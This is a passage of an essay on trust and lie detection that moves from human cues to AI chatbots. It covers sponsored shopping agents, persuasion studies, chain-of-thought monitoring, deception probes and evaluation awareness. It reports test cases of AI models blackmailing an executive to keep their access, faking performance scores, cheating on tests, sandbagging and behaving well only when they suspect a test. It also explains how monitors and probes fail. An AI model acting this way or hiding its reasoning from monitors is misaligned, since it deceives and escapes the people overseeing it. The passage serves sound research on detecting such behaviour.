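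Experiments that compare media suggest that the voice matters more to trust than the face. Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn (2021), in *Nonverbal content and trust*, sent people the same words as text, audio or video. Audio and video increased trust over text by similar amounts, though the size of the increase depended on whether the message included a promise. More trust does not necessarily mean better judgment, since a pleasant voice may make listeners trust honest and dishonest speakers equally.

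### When weak signals might be enough

Experiments on lie detection mostly test people who have just met, so a woman who has been married for twenty years could object that they don't apply to her. She knows how her husband normally behaves and has many chances to notice when he acts differently.

A wife who hears her husband repeat a lie could become much better at detecting it. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's collection had a d′ of 0.24. If she starts at that level and her errors on each occasion are independent, her combined d′ after n occasions is 0.24 × √n. She would reach a d′ of 1, or about 69% correct, after about 17 occasions, and a d′ of 2, or about 84% correct, after about 70. If he lies every week about where he goes on Thursdays, she would have 17 chances in four months.

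The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If he always looks relaxed when he lies, she will learn no more from watching him on the seventeenth Thursday than on the first. She also has four months to find a receipt or run into the friend he was supposed to be with, and most people who discover real lies do so through facts like these. Long acquaintance probably does make people easier to read, but it also provides other kinds of evidence.

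Another possibility is that weak signals prevent lies by making liars nervous about getting caught. Suppose that a lie is worth G to the liar if the listener believes it, that an accusation costs the accused person L, and that telling the truth earns nothing. At the laboratory rates, listeners accuse 47% of liars and 39% of honest people. Lying is then worthwhile if

0.53G − 0.47L > −0.39L,

which is true unless L is more than about 6.6 times G. The penalty for a $100 lie would have to be over $660, and 39% of honest people would have to pay it as well. Any system that punished people on such weak evidence would do honest people so much harm that they would soon avoid it.

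People are less likely to lie when they think they will be caught, so the popular belief that liars give themselves away through involuntary signals might prevent some lies even though it is mostly false. This deterrent would stop working on anyone who had read the research.

### A pen friend, a telephone deal and a swindler

People can come to trust each other without any involuntary emotional signals. Suppose that two people write to each other for ten years and never meet. He trusts what she writes about her garden, her divorce and her opinion of his poems, though he never sees her face or hears her voice. He can compare each letter with the earlier ones, and she would gain little by inventing a garden. Ten years of writing is also a reasonably hard-to-fake signal of friendship, since a swindler could make a few hundred dollars faster in other ways.

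If she then asks him for $5,000 to pay a hospital bill, ten years of honest letters about gardening are weak evidence of how she treats a loan, because she has never had a comparable reason to deceive him. He should find out whether the bill is real.

In a telephone deal, the buyer also hears the seller's voice. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, had 66 groups of three play an investment game for 30 rounds. Each player had 30 tokens per round. Tokens that a player invested alone doubled, and tokens invested with the group tripled and were shared equally. If everyone invested all their tokens with the group, each player got 90, but a player who invested alone while the other two invested with the group got 120.

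The groups talked after every five rounds, in person or by video, telephone or text chat. Groups that used cheap telephones earned nearly as much as those that met in person, and did as well as those that used a video system designed to allow eye contact. Text groups did significantly worse. Telephone and video groups took longer to start cooperating, and their cooperation broke down more easily between discussions. Cooperation also dropped at the end, when players no longer had future rounds to protect.

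This suggests that a buyer who orders paint by telephone loses little by not seeing the supplier, at least if both expect to do business again. She can also reduce the risk without relying on his voice, for example by paying by credit card or placing a small order first.

Swindlers are a harder case for the view that shared motives make trust safe. Suppose a charming man joins a church, learns the names of everyone's children and offers to invest members' savings. His voice and smile are convincing. When two members ask for their money back in the first year, he pays them promptly with interest, using other members' deposits.

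The members are wrong about his motives, and several tendencies that usually help them now work against them. Honest people expect honesty from others, the members believe him by default, and refusing to invest would feel like insulting him. Dunning and colleagues cite research in which clients found it harder to reject a financial adviser's advice after being told about a conflict of interest, because refusing would question the adviser's sincerity. So even members who know he earns a commission may find it hard to say no.

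Nobody can see a motive directly, so people have to infer it from something, but the members relied on a less useful kind of evidence. The man could smile without giving anything up, but the early repayments cost him money, and he would have stopped making them as soon as he planned to leave. An independent bank statement would have been better evidence than either. A member who asked for one would have found out that the money was gone, however honest the man looked.

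These cases support the negative half of the original argument better than the positive half. Pen friends and telephone customers show that trust can be well placed with few or no bodily signals, and the swindler shows that it can be misplaced even when the signals are good. There is good evidence that moral feelings are one reason strangers are trustworthy with small sums, although 12 of Berg's 28 trustees kept nearly everything. Reputation and penalties explain trustworthiness better when people expect to deal with each other again, and they matter more as the sums grow. Hardin's encapsulated interest probably explains much of the trust between friends and regular partners, but it is hard to test separately from reputation. A mechanic who values a customer and one who values her money will both fix her brakes, and they would act differently only when her future business no longer matters,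 such as on their last day before retirement.

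## What changes when the speaker is an AI

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has little more than its words to judge by, much like the pen friends. But the woman who wrote about her garden had a conscience and a reputation, and her correspondent could assume that she was a lot like him. An AI has no nervous system whose reactions might show in its voice or face. It can easily express sympathy, however bad the advice that follows. Its motives are also harder to work out, because more than one company may have shaped its answers. Losing the bodily signals probably matters little, since listeners used them so poorly, but losing any sense of what the speaker wants may matter much more.

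### No body to leak

Leakage requires two systems that can produce conflicting signals, such as the brain areas behind voluntary and spontaneous expressions. A talking AI has no such pair. Software generates its words, its voice and, in some products, the movements of an animated face, so any tremble in the voice is generated too. Adrenaline can make a liar's voice shake against his wishes, but no similar mechanism makes a synthetic voice sound different when a sentence is false.

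Bond and DePaulo's results suggest that the lack of a face and voice matters less than it seems to, since judges with only a transcript detected lies about as well as judges who could see and hear the speaker. A customer who reads a chatbot's reply should therefore be almost as good at spotting a lie as one who watches a person say the same thing.

Those judges were assessing humans, though, whose lies contain weak cues such as missing detail. A language model can supply as much detail for a false story as for a true one, so its words might be worse evidence than a person's.

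### Catching a chatbot in a lie

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, tested whether people could spot a lying chatbot, using a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players read a short case file, such as one about an offensive message sent from the festival's email account, and could then ask each of two suspects up to four questions. Both suspects were chatbots running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers instructed one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to deceive, and told both that the player would shut off whichever seemed guilty. Players picked the liar in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, when guessing would give 50%.

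This looks better than the 54% that people achieve with human liars, but comparing two suspects is easier than judging one statement. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, a judge who has to choose between a liar and a truth-teller will be right with probability

Φ(d′ / √2).

For Bond and DePaulo's average d′ of 0.24, this gives 56.7%. The players spotted a lying chatbot about as well as people spot a lying stranger. The match is closer than we should expect, because the margin of error is about five points either way and laboratory judges usually can't ask questions.

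Asking more questions didn't help. Players who asked all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused a chatbot outright did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

The deceptive chatbot's style contained some clues that it was lying. It asked the player a question in return three times as often as the truthful one, hedged in 30% of its replies compared with 17%, and wrote slightly less. A simple formula based on these differences and the use of ellipses identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Candussio and colleagues think the players missed the clues because they were checking the suspects' stories rather than their style.

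An AI can therefore give itself away without feeling anything. But the formula was based on one model playing three scenarios in Italian under very similar instructions. The researchers tested it on games they had left out when fitting it, which makes it less likely that the result was a fluke of particular games but doesn't show that the formula would work on a model with different habits. The formula for televised appeals seemed even more accurate at first, but it did worse when ten Brinke tried it on new cases. A developer who read the festival results could also instruct a chatbot to stop answering questions with questions.

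### Faked faces and voices

AI can also appear in human form. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, recording, video or text meant to pass as real. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, pooled experiments in which people tried to tell deepfakes from genuine material.

| Material | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
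| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every range includes 50%, so people may be no better than chance with any of these materials. On a second measure in the same analysis, the odds ratio, people did worse than chance. Help such as training with feedback or AI support raised accuracy to about 65%. The search for papers ended in October 2024, and the tools for making deepfakes have improved since then.

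Detecting a fake recording is a different task from detecting a lie, since a deepfake can state the correct train times and a genuine video can show a murderer pleading for the return of the wife he killed. Deepfakes undermine people's ability to recognize someone they know, which they had more reason to rely on than a stranger's manner. If a father gets a distressed call asking for money in his daughter's voice, knowing her voice well won't help him if it has been cloned, so he should hang up and call her usual number.

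### Sympathy that costs nothing

A signal is reliable if faking it isn't worth the trouble. Human warmth is only partly reliable, because people can smile on purpose. But being kind to someone for years takes time that a swindler could spend on other victims, so ten years of tender letters used to be some evidence of sincerity. A program can write such letters to a million people every evening, and it can generate "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" just as easily whether it was built to comfort people or to rob them.

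Listeners should therefore give an AI's emotional language almost no weight as evidence of good intentions, but it seems to win their trust anyway. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, a person and a language model that concealed it was an AI. Both partners followed the same romance-scam playbook. Participants came to trust the model more, and 46% complied with its request, significantly more than complied with the person's.

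When the researchers then revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. So the AI differed from a human in ways people could notice once they had a reason to look. Some had briefly doubted their partner during the week, usually because it seemed to know about everything. Truth-default theory predicts this, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties among the things that can make people suspicious, though a hidden goal can do so only if people see some sign of it.

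People who know they are talking to a machine can also come to trust it. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. Participants' trust grew from familiarity as the AI's replies became more personal. The positive, personalized language also seemed to discourage them from remembering that it came from a machine. A sample of 24 frequent users can't show how common this is, because people who found the same language hollow would probably have stopped using the AI.

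More emotion doesn't always produce more trust. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, reports that people feel more empathy for a chatbot or robot as it becomes more humanlike, but that this may reverse when it becomes too humanlike. Another review, *Feeling Machines* (2025), finds that people often trust emotionally expressive AI highly at first but lose that trust easily, especially when the AI responds badly to something intimate. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with a charity chatbot, neither the authority conveyed by the chatbot's language nor its style of reasoning affected how much people trusted it.

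If AI makes warm messages easy to produce, warmth from people may also mean less. The 2025 survey describes research in which people trusted an email partner less if they suspected that AI had helped to write the messages. Signaling theory would predict this, because a thoughtful email is weaker evidence that the sender spent time thinking about the recipient when AI might have written it.

A company can still send a costly signal on its chatbot's behalf by risking its own money. Suppose a shop offers free returns, each of which costs it $100, and 5% of customers return a table after honest advice but 40% do after exaggerated advice. Returns then cost the shop $5 per sale if the chatbot is honest and $40 if it exaggerates, so exaggeration is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $35 extra per sale. The customer therefore learns more from the returns policy than from the chatbot's friendliness.

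### A friend, a salesman and the seller's chatbot

Suppose a woman hears that an oak dining table is worth $300 more than a pine one. If a friend tells her, she knows he gains nothing from the sale and would like her to be happy with it. He may have poor taste, but he has no reason to mislead her. If a salesman tells her, she assumes he earns a commission and discounts the advice. He may still avoid an outright lie, because he would be ashamed or she might complain to his manager.

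The seller's chatbot could use the same words, and shops already have such chatbots. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an advertisement in ChatGPT talk to an AI that speaks for the advertiser. The product in OpenAI's example is a dining table. More than a million businesses use a similar service from Meta on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, an advertising industry briefing.

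The woman now has at least three possible motives to think about:

- The operator, meaning the shop that deploys the chatbot, wants to sell the table. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* reports that advertisers can set up such an agent with their own instructions, which customers presumably won't see.
- The developer, OpenAI, earns money from advertisers but also wants people to keep using ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Sponsored conversations are separate from those answers, and OpenAI labels them.
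- Training may have given the model tendencies that neither company chose. Candussio and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on people's ratings can reward agreeable answers over truthful ones. A chatbot might then praise the oak table because the woman has already said that she loves it.

When a shopper asks a shop's own chatbot about a table, the shop's motive is the best guide to which answers to trust. She can treat the chatbot like a salesman, believing it about how many people the table seats, since a false answer would lead to a complaint, and discounting its opinion of what the table is worth. She can do this because the chatbot is labeled as the shop's. If she asked a general assistant that she thought of as neutral, she would have to consider the developer's motives and whether anyone had paid for the answer. Tendencies from training are the hardest to allow for,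 because even the developer may not know about them.

OpenAI also says that its early tests had no effect on measures of consumer trust. This shows that users kept trusting ChatGPT, but not whether their trust was justified.

Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment on what a model does when its operator's interests conflict with the user's. Researchers had 23 models act as assistants that could recommend either a cheap flight or a more expensive one that would earn the operator a commission. They only suggested the operator's interest to the models, to see how far they would favor the operator without being ordered to. The results differed from model to model. The researchers note that ChatGPT's current advertisements appear outside the text of the answer, so the subtler distortions they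 studied, such as leaving out a price, couldn't yet occur there.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short request from the user, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, removed the effect of sponsorship in every one, except when the sponsored products could harm the user. Even so, this remedy gives chatbots an advantage over salesmen, whose commission doesn't disappear when a customer asks for a comparison.

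A user will ask for that comparison only if she suspects she needs it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterward they asked participants whether the system had favored any products, and which. Detection in the table is the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed nothing.

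| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

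The persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 39% of people, and fewer than a quarter of its users noticed any bias. Hiding the chatbot's aim made the bias harder to spot but also made the chatbot much less effective.

The result with labels is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes that people will protect themselves by considering motives. Participants knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, and more than half chose one of those anyway. They arguably lost nothing by it, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others on average, and participants were about as willing to give up their chosen book for $1 in every group. But real sellers have reason to promote whatever earns them the most. To learn whether labels protect people when it matters, researchers would need to test sponsored books that were worse or more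 expensive.

The speakers' incentive in the experiments by Bond's team was unusually strong, but knowing it helped judges many times more than seeing a speaker's face in addition to hearing the voice does. The homeowner could use her contractor's report because she knew roughly how much extra work he wanted, but most of Salvi's book buyers didn't know there was anything to correct for.

People can also manage without reading motives, because most strangers have enough conscience to behave well, as Dunning's anonymous partners did. People have no comparable reason to expect this of an AI, whose honesty depends on its training and instructions. An AI may be just as honest, but people can't infer that by assuming it is like them.

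### More persuasive than experts

The lack of a face doesn't make an AI less convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either a person or an AI. In the first, the person or AI tried to change participants' minds about a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

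In the last experiment, professional fundraisers competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children from people who had just earned a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the results don't show how they would respond if they knew it was an AI.

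The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

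A lack of detail is one of the better cues to human lying, but it is less useful with an AI, which can easily produce 37 claims whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of .05).

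Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to nearly zero. Everyone was writing to a stranger, so a friend or a family doctor might do much better against an AI than a debating champion did.

People could in principle learn from experience which AI to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was always right for some advisers and always wrong for others.

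| | Followed the adviser that was always right | Followed the adviser that was always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned it | 38% | 48% |

When people weren't shown the answers, they trusted the two advisers about equally, since the gap in the second row is not reliable evidence of a difference. The questions were hard, and people working alone did about as well as guessing, so they couldn't judge the advice directly. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). Across the conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

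A track record is as useful for judging an AI as for judging a mechanic, provided that someone finds out whether the advice was right. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe will know the same day, but one who asks about a pension may not know for thirty years.

### Fewer reasons to lie

One can argue that this worry is misplaced, because an AI lacks most of the reasons people have for lying. Levine, Kim and Hamel found that people seldom lie unless the truth is a problem for them. A chatbot has no affair to hide, no debts and no job to lose. If it has no fear or vanity either, the truth should rarely be a problem for it, and a customer might be safer with a chatbot than with a salesman who is behind on his rent.

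This is a good argument about a chatbot that nobody has given a reason to mislead, but instructions can supply a reason as easily as an emotion can. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without mentioning feelings. A model's output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of what the model's training data or context shows to be true, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model fulfill its instructions. The chatbot suspects at the science festival fit this definition. The one that lied did not have to feel guilt, because a prompt that told it to avoid being shut off and allowed it to deceive was enough.

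An AI's honesty also depends on its circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models in 28 professional scenarios, comparing neutral versions with versions that added pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. The models' tendency to deceive varied greatly with the task and conditions, and a model that rarely deceived in the neutral version could still be prone to deception in the others. Most people are similarly honest until the truth becomes inconvenient. An AI's honest answers to routine questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when its operator needs a sale.

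Fear and vanity also keep people honest. The paint supplier sent the paint because he wanted repeat orders, and the salesman may avoid lying because he would be ashamed to be caught. An AI without these feelings lacks some reasons to lie and some reasons to be honest, and nobody can tell from first principles which difference matters more.

A dishonest salesman misleads the customers he meets, but a shop whose instructions lead its chatbot to exaggerate will mislead customers in every conversation where the subject comes up. On the other hand, anyone can ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times, with and without giving it a reason to exaggerate, and compare the answers.

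## What can be read in an AI in place of a bodily tell

Researchers can question a language model over and over as if each time were the first, because it can start every run with no memory of the others. A human suspect would remember the earlier interviews. Researchers can also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and measure the activity inside the network while it produces a sentence.

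These methods could help detect lies by AI, as watching the face and hands was supposed to do with people, but they could fail for the same reasons. People control much of what they show, observers rarely know how a stranger behaves when honest, and cues that identified killers in one set of televised appeals didn't identify them in the next.

### The chain of thought

A language model writes its text piece by piece and works from everything it has already written. Some models use this to solve hard problems in stages, writing out a chain of thought before giving an answer that draws on it. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this helps because a model can do only a limited amount of work silently in one pass through its network, and it can make up for that limit by writing out its reasoning. A model that needs several steps to plan a deception may therefore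 have to write some of them down.

In a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an AI was much more open about its intentions in its reasoning than in the message it then sent. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an executive who was about to restrict its access was having an affair. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that it would let him know it had information about his affair and expected him to stop. It then sent him a polite email that mentioned "sensitive personal information" and suggested discussing alternatives.

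Reading a model's reasoning has also worked where other methods failed. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Cooney and others, who found that many models trained to lie don't hold the belief they deny, so they aren't strictly lying. Cooney's group built new models that did hold it. Detectors based on internal activity did much worse on these models, but a language model that judged their chains of thought still did well.

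Chain-of-thought monitoring works only as long as the model controls its reasoning less than its answers. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could control its chain of thought better. Forkast, a news site, gives OpenAI's figures for this control as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

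OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both results can be true, because a model can break fewer rules than another and still leave a worse record of what it did.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, and that the bigger worry for some safety experts is that other companies will copy and extend it until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry standard on keeping models' reasoning readable.

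Training could also make a model's reasoning less revealing. Ekman and Friesen expected the hands and feet to stop revealing lies once liars learned to pay attention to them. Similarly, if developers reward a model for harmless-looking reasoning, it may learn to produce that reasoning without changing its behavior. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of Sofroniew's research, warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying state in place and teach the model to mask it.

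### Classifiers that read internal activity

While a model produces a sentence, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, called activations. A **probe** is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score. To build one, researchers record the activations for answers they know to be lies and for answers they know to be honest. One common method is to average each group and subtract:

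d = (average for lies) − (average for honest answers).

The probe then multiplies each activation in a new answer by the matching number in d and adds the results to get a score. A higher score means the activity looks more like the activity during the lies.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its **AUROC**, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The average person judging other people's lies would get about 0.57.

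An honest baseline is easier to establish for a model than for a stranger. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is not under pressure to lie. Saying something else under pressure counts as a lie, but a mistake the model makes consistently does not.

A model's internal activity can also reveal a lie when its answer is confident. In an experiment on one model, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that used only the model's outputs with one that read its activations. As the model gave its wrong answers more confidently, the first detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the second's stayed near 0.95.

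Probes can do worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other sets of answers. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on "sandbagging", which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Probes trained on those sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned a different signal.

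Retraining the probe partly fixed this. A language model described what different patterns of activity in the role-play data seemed to represent, and the retrained probe used only the patterns it rated most likely to apply elsewhere. This raised the 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score rose only to 0.662. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

A probe can also look general when it isn't. A probe that *Rift* (2026) trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers, but *Rift* acknowledges that the lies may have shared a template the probe could recognize. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests did badly when conditions changed. Training on a wider range of writing styles brought the score on unfamiliar styles back to about 0.98, so some of the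 fragility can be fixed, but a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie.

The hardest set in Liars' Bench contains models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question, though earlier checks showed that they did know it. On one model, the benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12, meaning it rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie 88% of the time. A lie and an honest reply in this set can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Because nearly all the lies were denials, a rule that treated every such denial as a lie would have scored 0.916 without any access to the model's internals. The televised appeals had a similar flaw, since the speaker's relationship to the victim was a better guide to lying than the speaker's face.

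Al Zami and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording. They gave models 60 questions the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each one. The difference in average activity between the two sets should then reflect whether the model knew the answer. Used as a probe, this difference separated lies from honest denials with identical wording on two models, narrowly did so on a third, and failed on the fourth.

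They also set each of six detectors to flag only 1% of the honest answers in a set. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. The table shows how many flagged answers would be lies at that rate.

| Share of answers that are lies | Flagged answers that are lies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a lie by 47, while a human judge's verdict multiplies them by about 1.2. The figure of 47 is the best of several results, and it depends on calibrating the detector on honest answers from the same setting. When the threshold came from ordinary requests instead, a probe that ranked the denials well still flagged none of the lies.

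### Words the model hasn't written

A probe gives a score for one property that researchers chose in advance. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), used a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the model is disposed to use. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity affects the network's final layer, then and later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. If h is the activity, J is that average effect, and W is the table the network uses to turn its final activity into scores for words, then, apart from a rescaling step,

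word scores = W × J × h.

The top words on the list don't have to appear in the text. When a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer.

Models have only partial control over these patterns. When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, it was less active than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. This is fairly close to Darwin's idea that suppression only partly succeeds.

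The lens has also picked up misbehavior. During a check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. Anthropic trained another model to write sabotaged code, and the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests. Nothing similar appeared for an unmodified model.

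But a word that appears in the lens doesn't prove that the model intends wrongdoing. When the released version of Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the executive's affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", yet this version never blackmailed him. The words may only reflect that the emails made blackmail possible, which an honest reader would also notice. To use the lens as a lie detector, researchers would need to know how often "manipulation" appears while a model does honest work.

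The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its results in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Anthropic developed the method and tested it on its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Emotion-like states

Sofroniew and colleagues searched Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for something like the emotions that Ekman thought a liar's face would reveal. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its activity as it processed the stories, and averaged the activity for each emotion. The patterns they found respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern became stronger as the dose rose to a dangerous level.

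They then artificially strengthened or weakened some patterns and watched what the model did. The table shows results from one version of the blackmail scenario and from a programming task with an impossible time limit, where the model could pass the tests only by cheating.

| Change to the model | Blackmailed | Cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
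| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

When "calm" was reduced, the model's text became obviously agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. When "desperate" was increased, the model cheated just as often, but its reasoning on the programming task looked composed, so even a careful reader would have seen no sign of the state driving the cheating. Measuring the model's internal activity could have revealed that state, and Anthropic suggests using such measurements as an early warning.

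Whether these states are emotions is disputed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they change a model's output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. A more practical problem for detecting lies is that the pattern may represent someone else's emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a user or a fictional character. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern rose when the model read the executive's panicked email.

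The pattern also rose during an ordinary coding session as the model neared the limit on how much text it could process. An alarm based on desperation would therefore go off for models that were honestly struggling with their work, which is the Othello error again.

Sofroniew's group also trained a classifier to recognize emotions a character was hiding. On examples it hadn't seen, it picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion. They concluded it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

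### Running the same situation many times

Researchers can run a model many times to measure how often it does something, which a single conversation can't show. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each, and the blackmail rate depended on the version. Researchers can also change one detail, such as whether the model's operator earns a commission, and keep everything else the same. The runs without the commission then give a baseline for honest behavior, a better one than any interrogator can get from a suspect.

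Rare behavior takes a lot of runs to find. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs will show no misbehavior 61% of the time. To be 95% sure of seeing a behavior at least once, researchers need about 3/p runs, where p is the fraction of runs in which it happens. That is 300 runs if it happens once in 100 and 3,000 if it happens once in 1,000. A chatbot that misbehaved in one of every 1,000 conversations would do so 1,000 times a day if it had a million conversations a day.

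The results also apply only to the version and situation tested. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of one scenario, and the released version never did. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the difference to the released version recognizing the scenario as a test, so the drop may not be an improvement.

This is called **evaluation awareness**, and it is the biggest weakness of repeated testing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests, always behaves well in those, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate p. Researchers will then measure a rate of

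(1 − a) × p.

At 20.6%, the tests would miss only about a fifth of the misbehavior. At 95%, a model that misbehaved in 20% of real situations would do so in 1% of tests, and would look safe. More runs wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of that 1% more precise.

A model can also recognize a test without writing that down, so counting the mentions of tests in its reasoning underestimates how often it recognizes one. Anthropic found "fake" and "fictional" in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything about the blackmail scenario. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to recognizing tests, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This might have disturbed other processing too, but the simplest explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected the scenario was staged.

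Human volunteers also know they are in an experiment, but they usually can't work out from this which answer will get them approved for release.

### Who can check what

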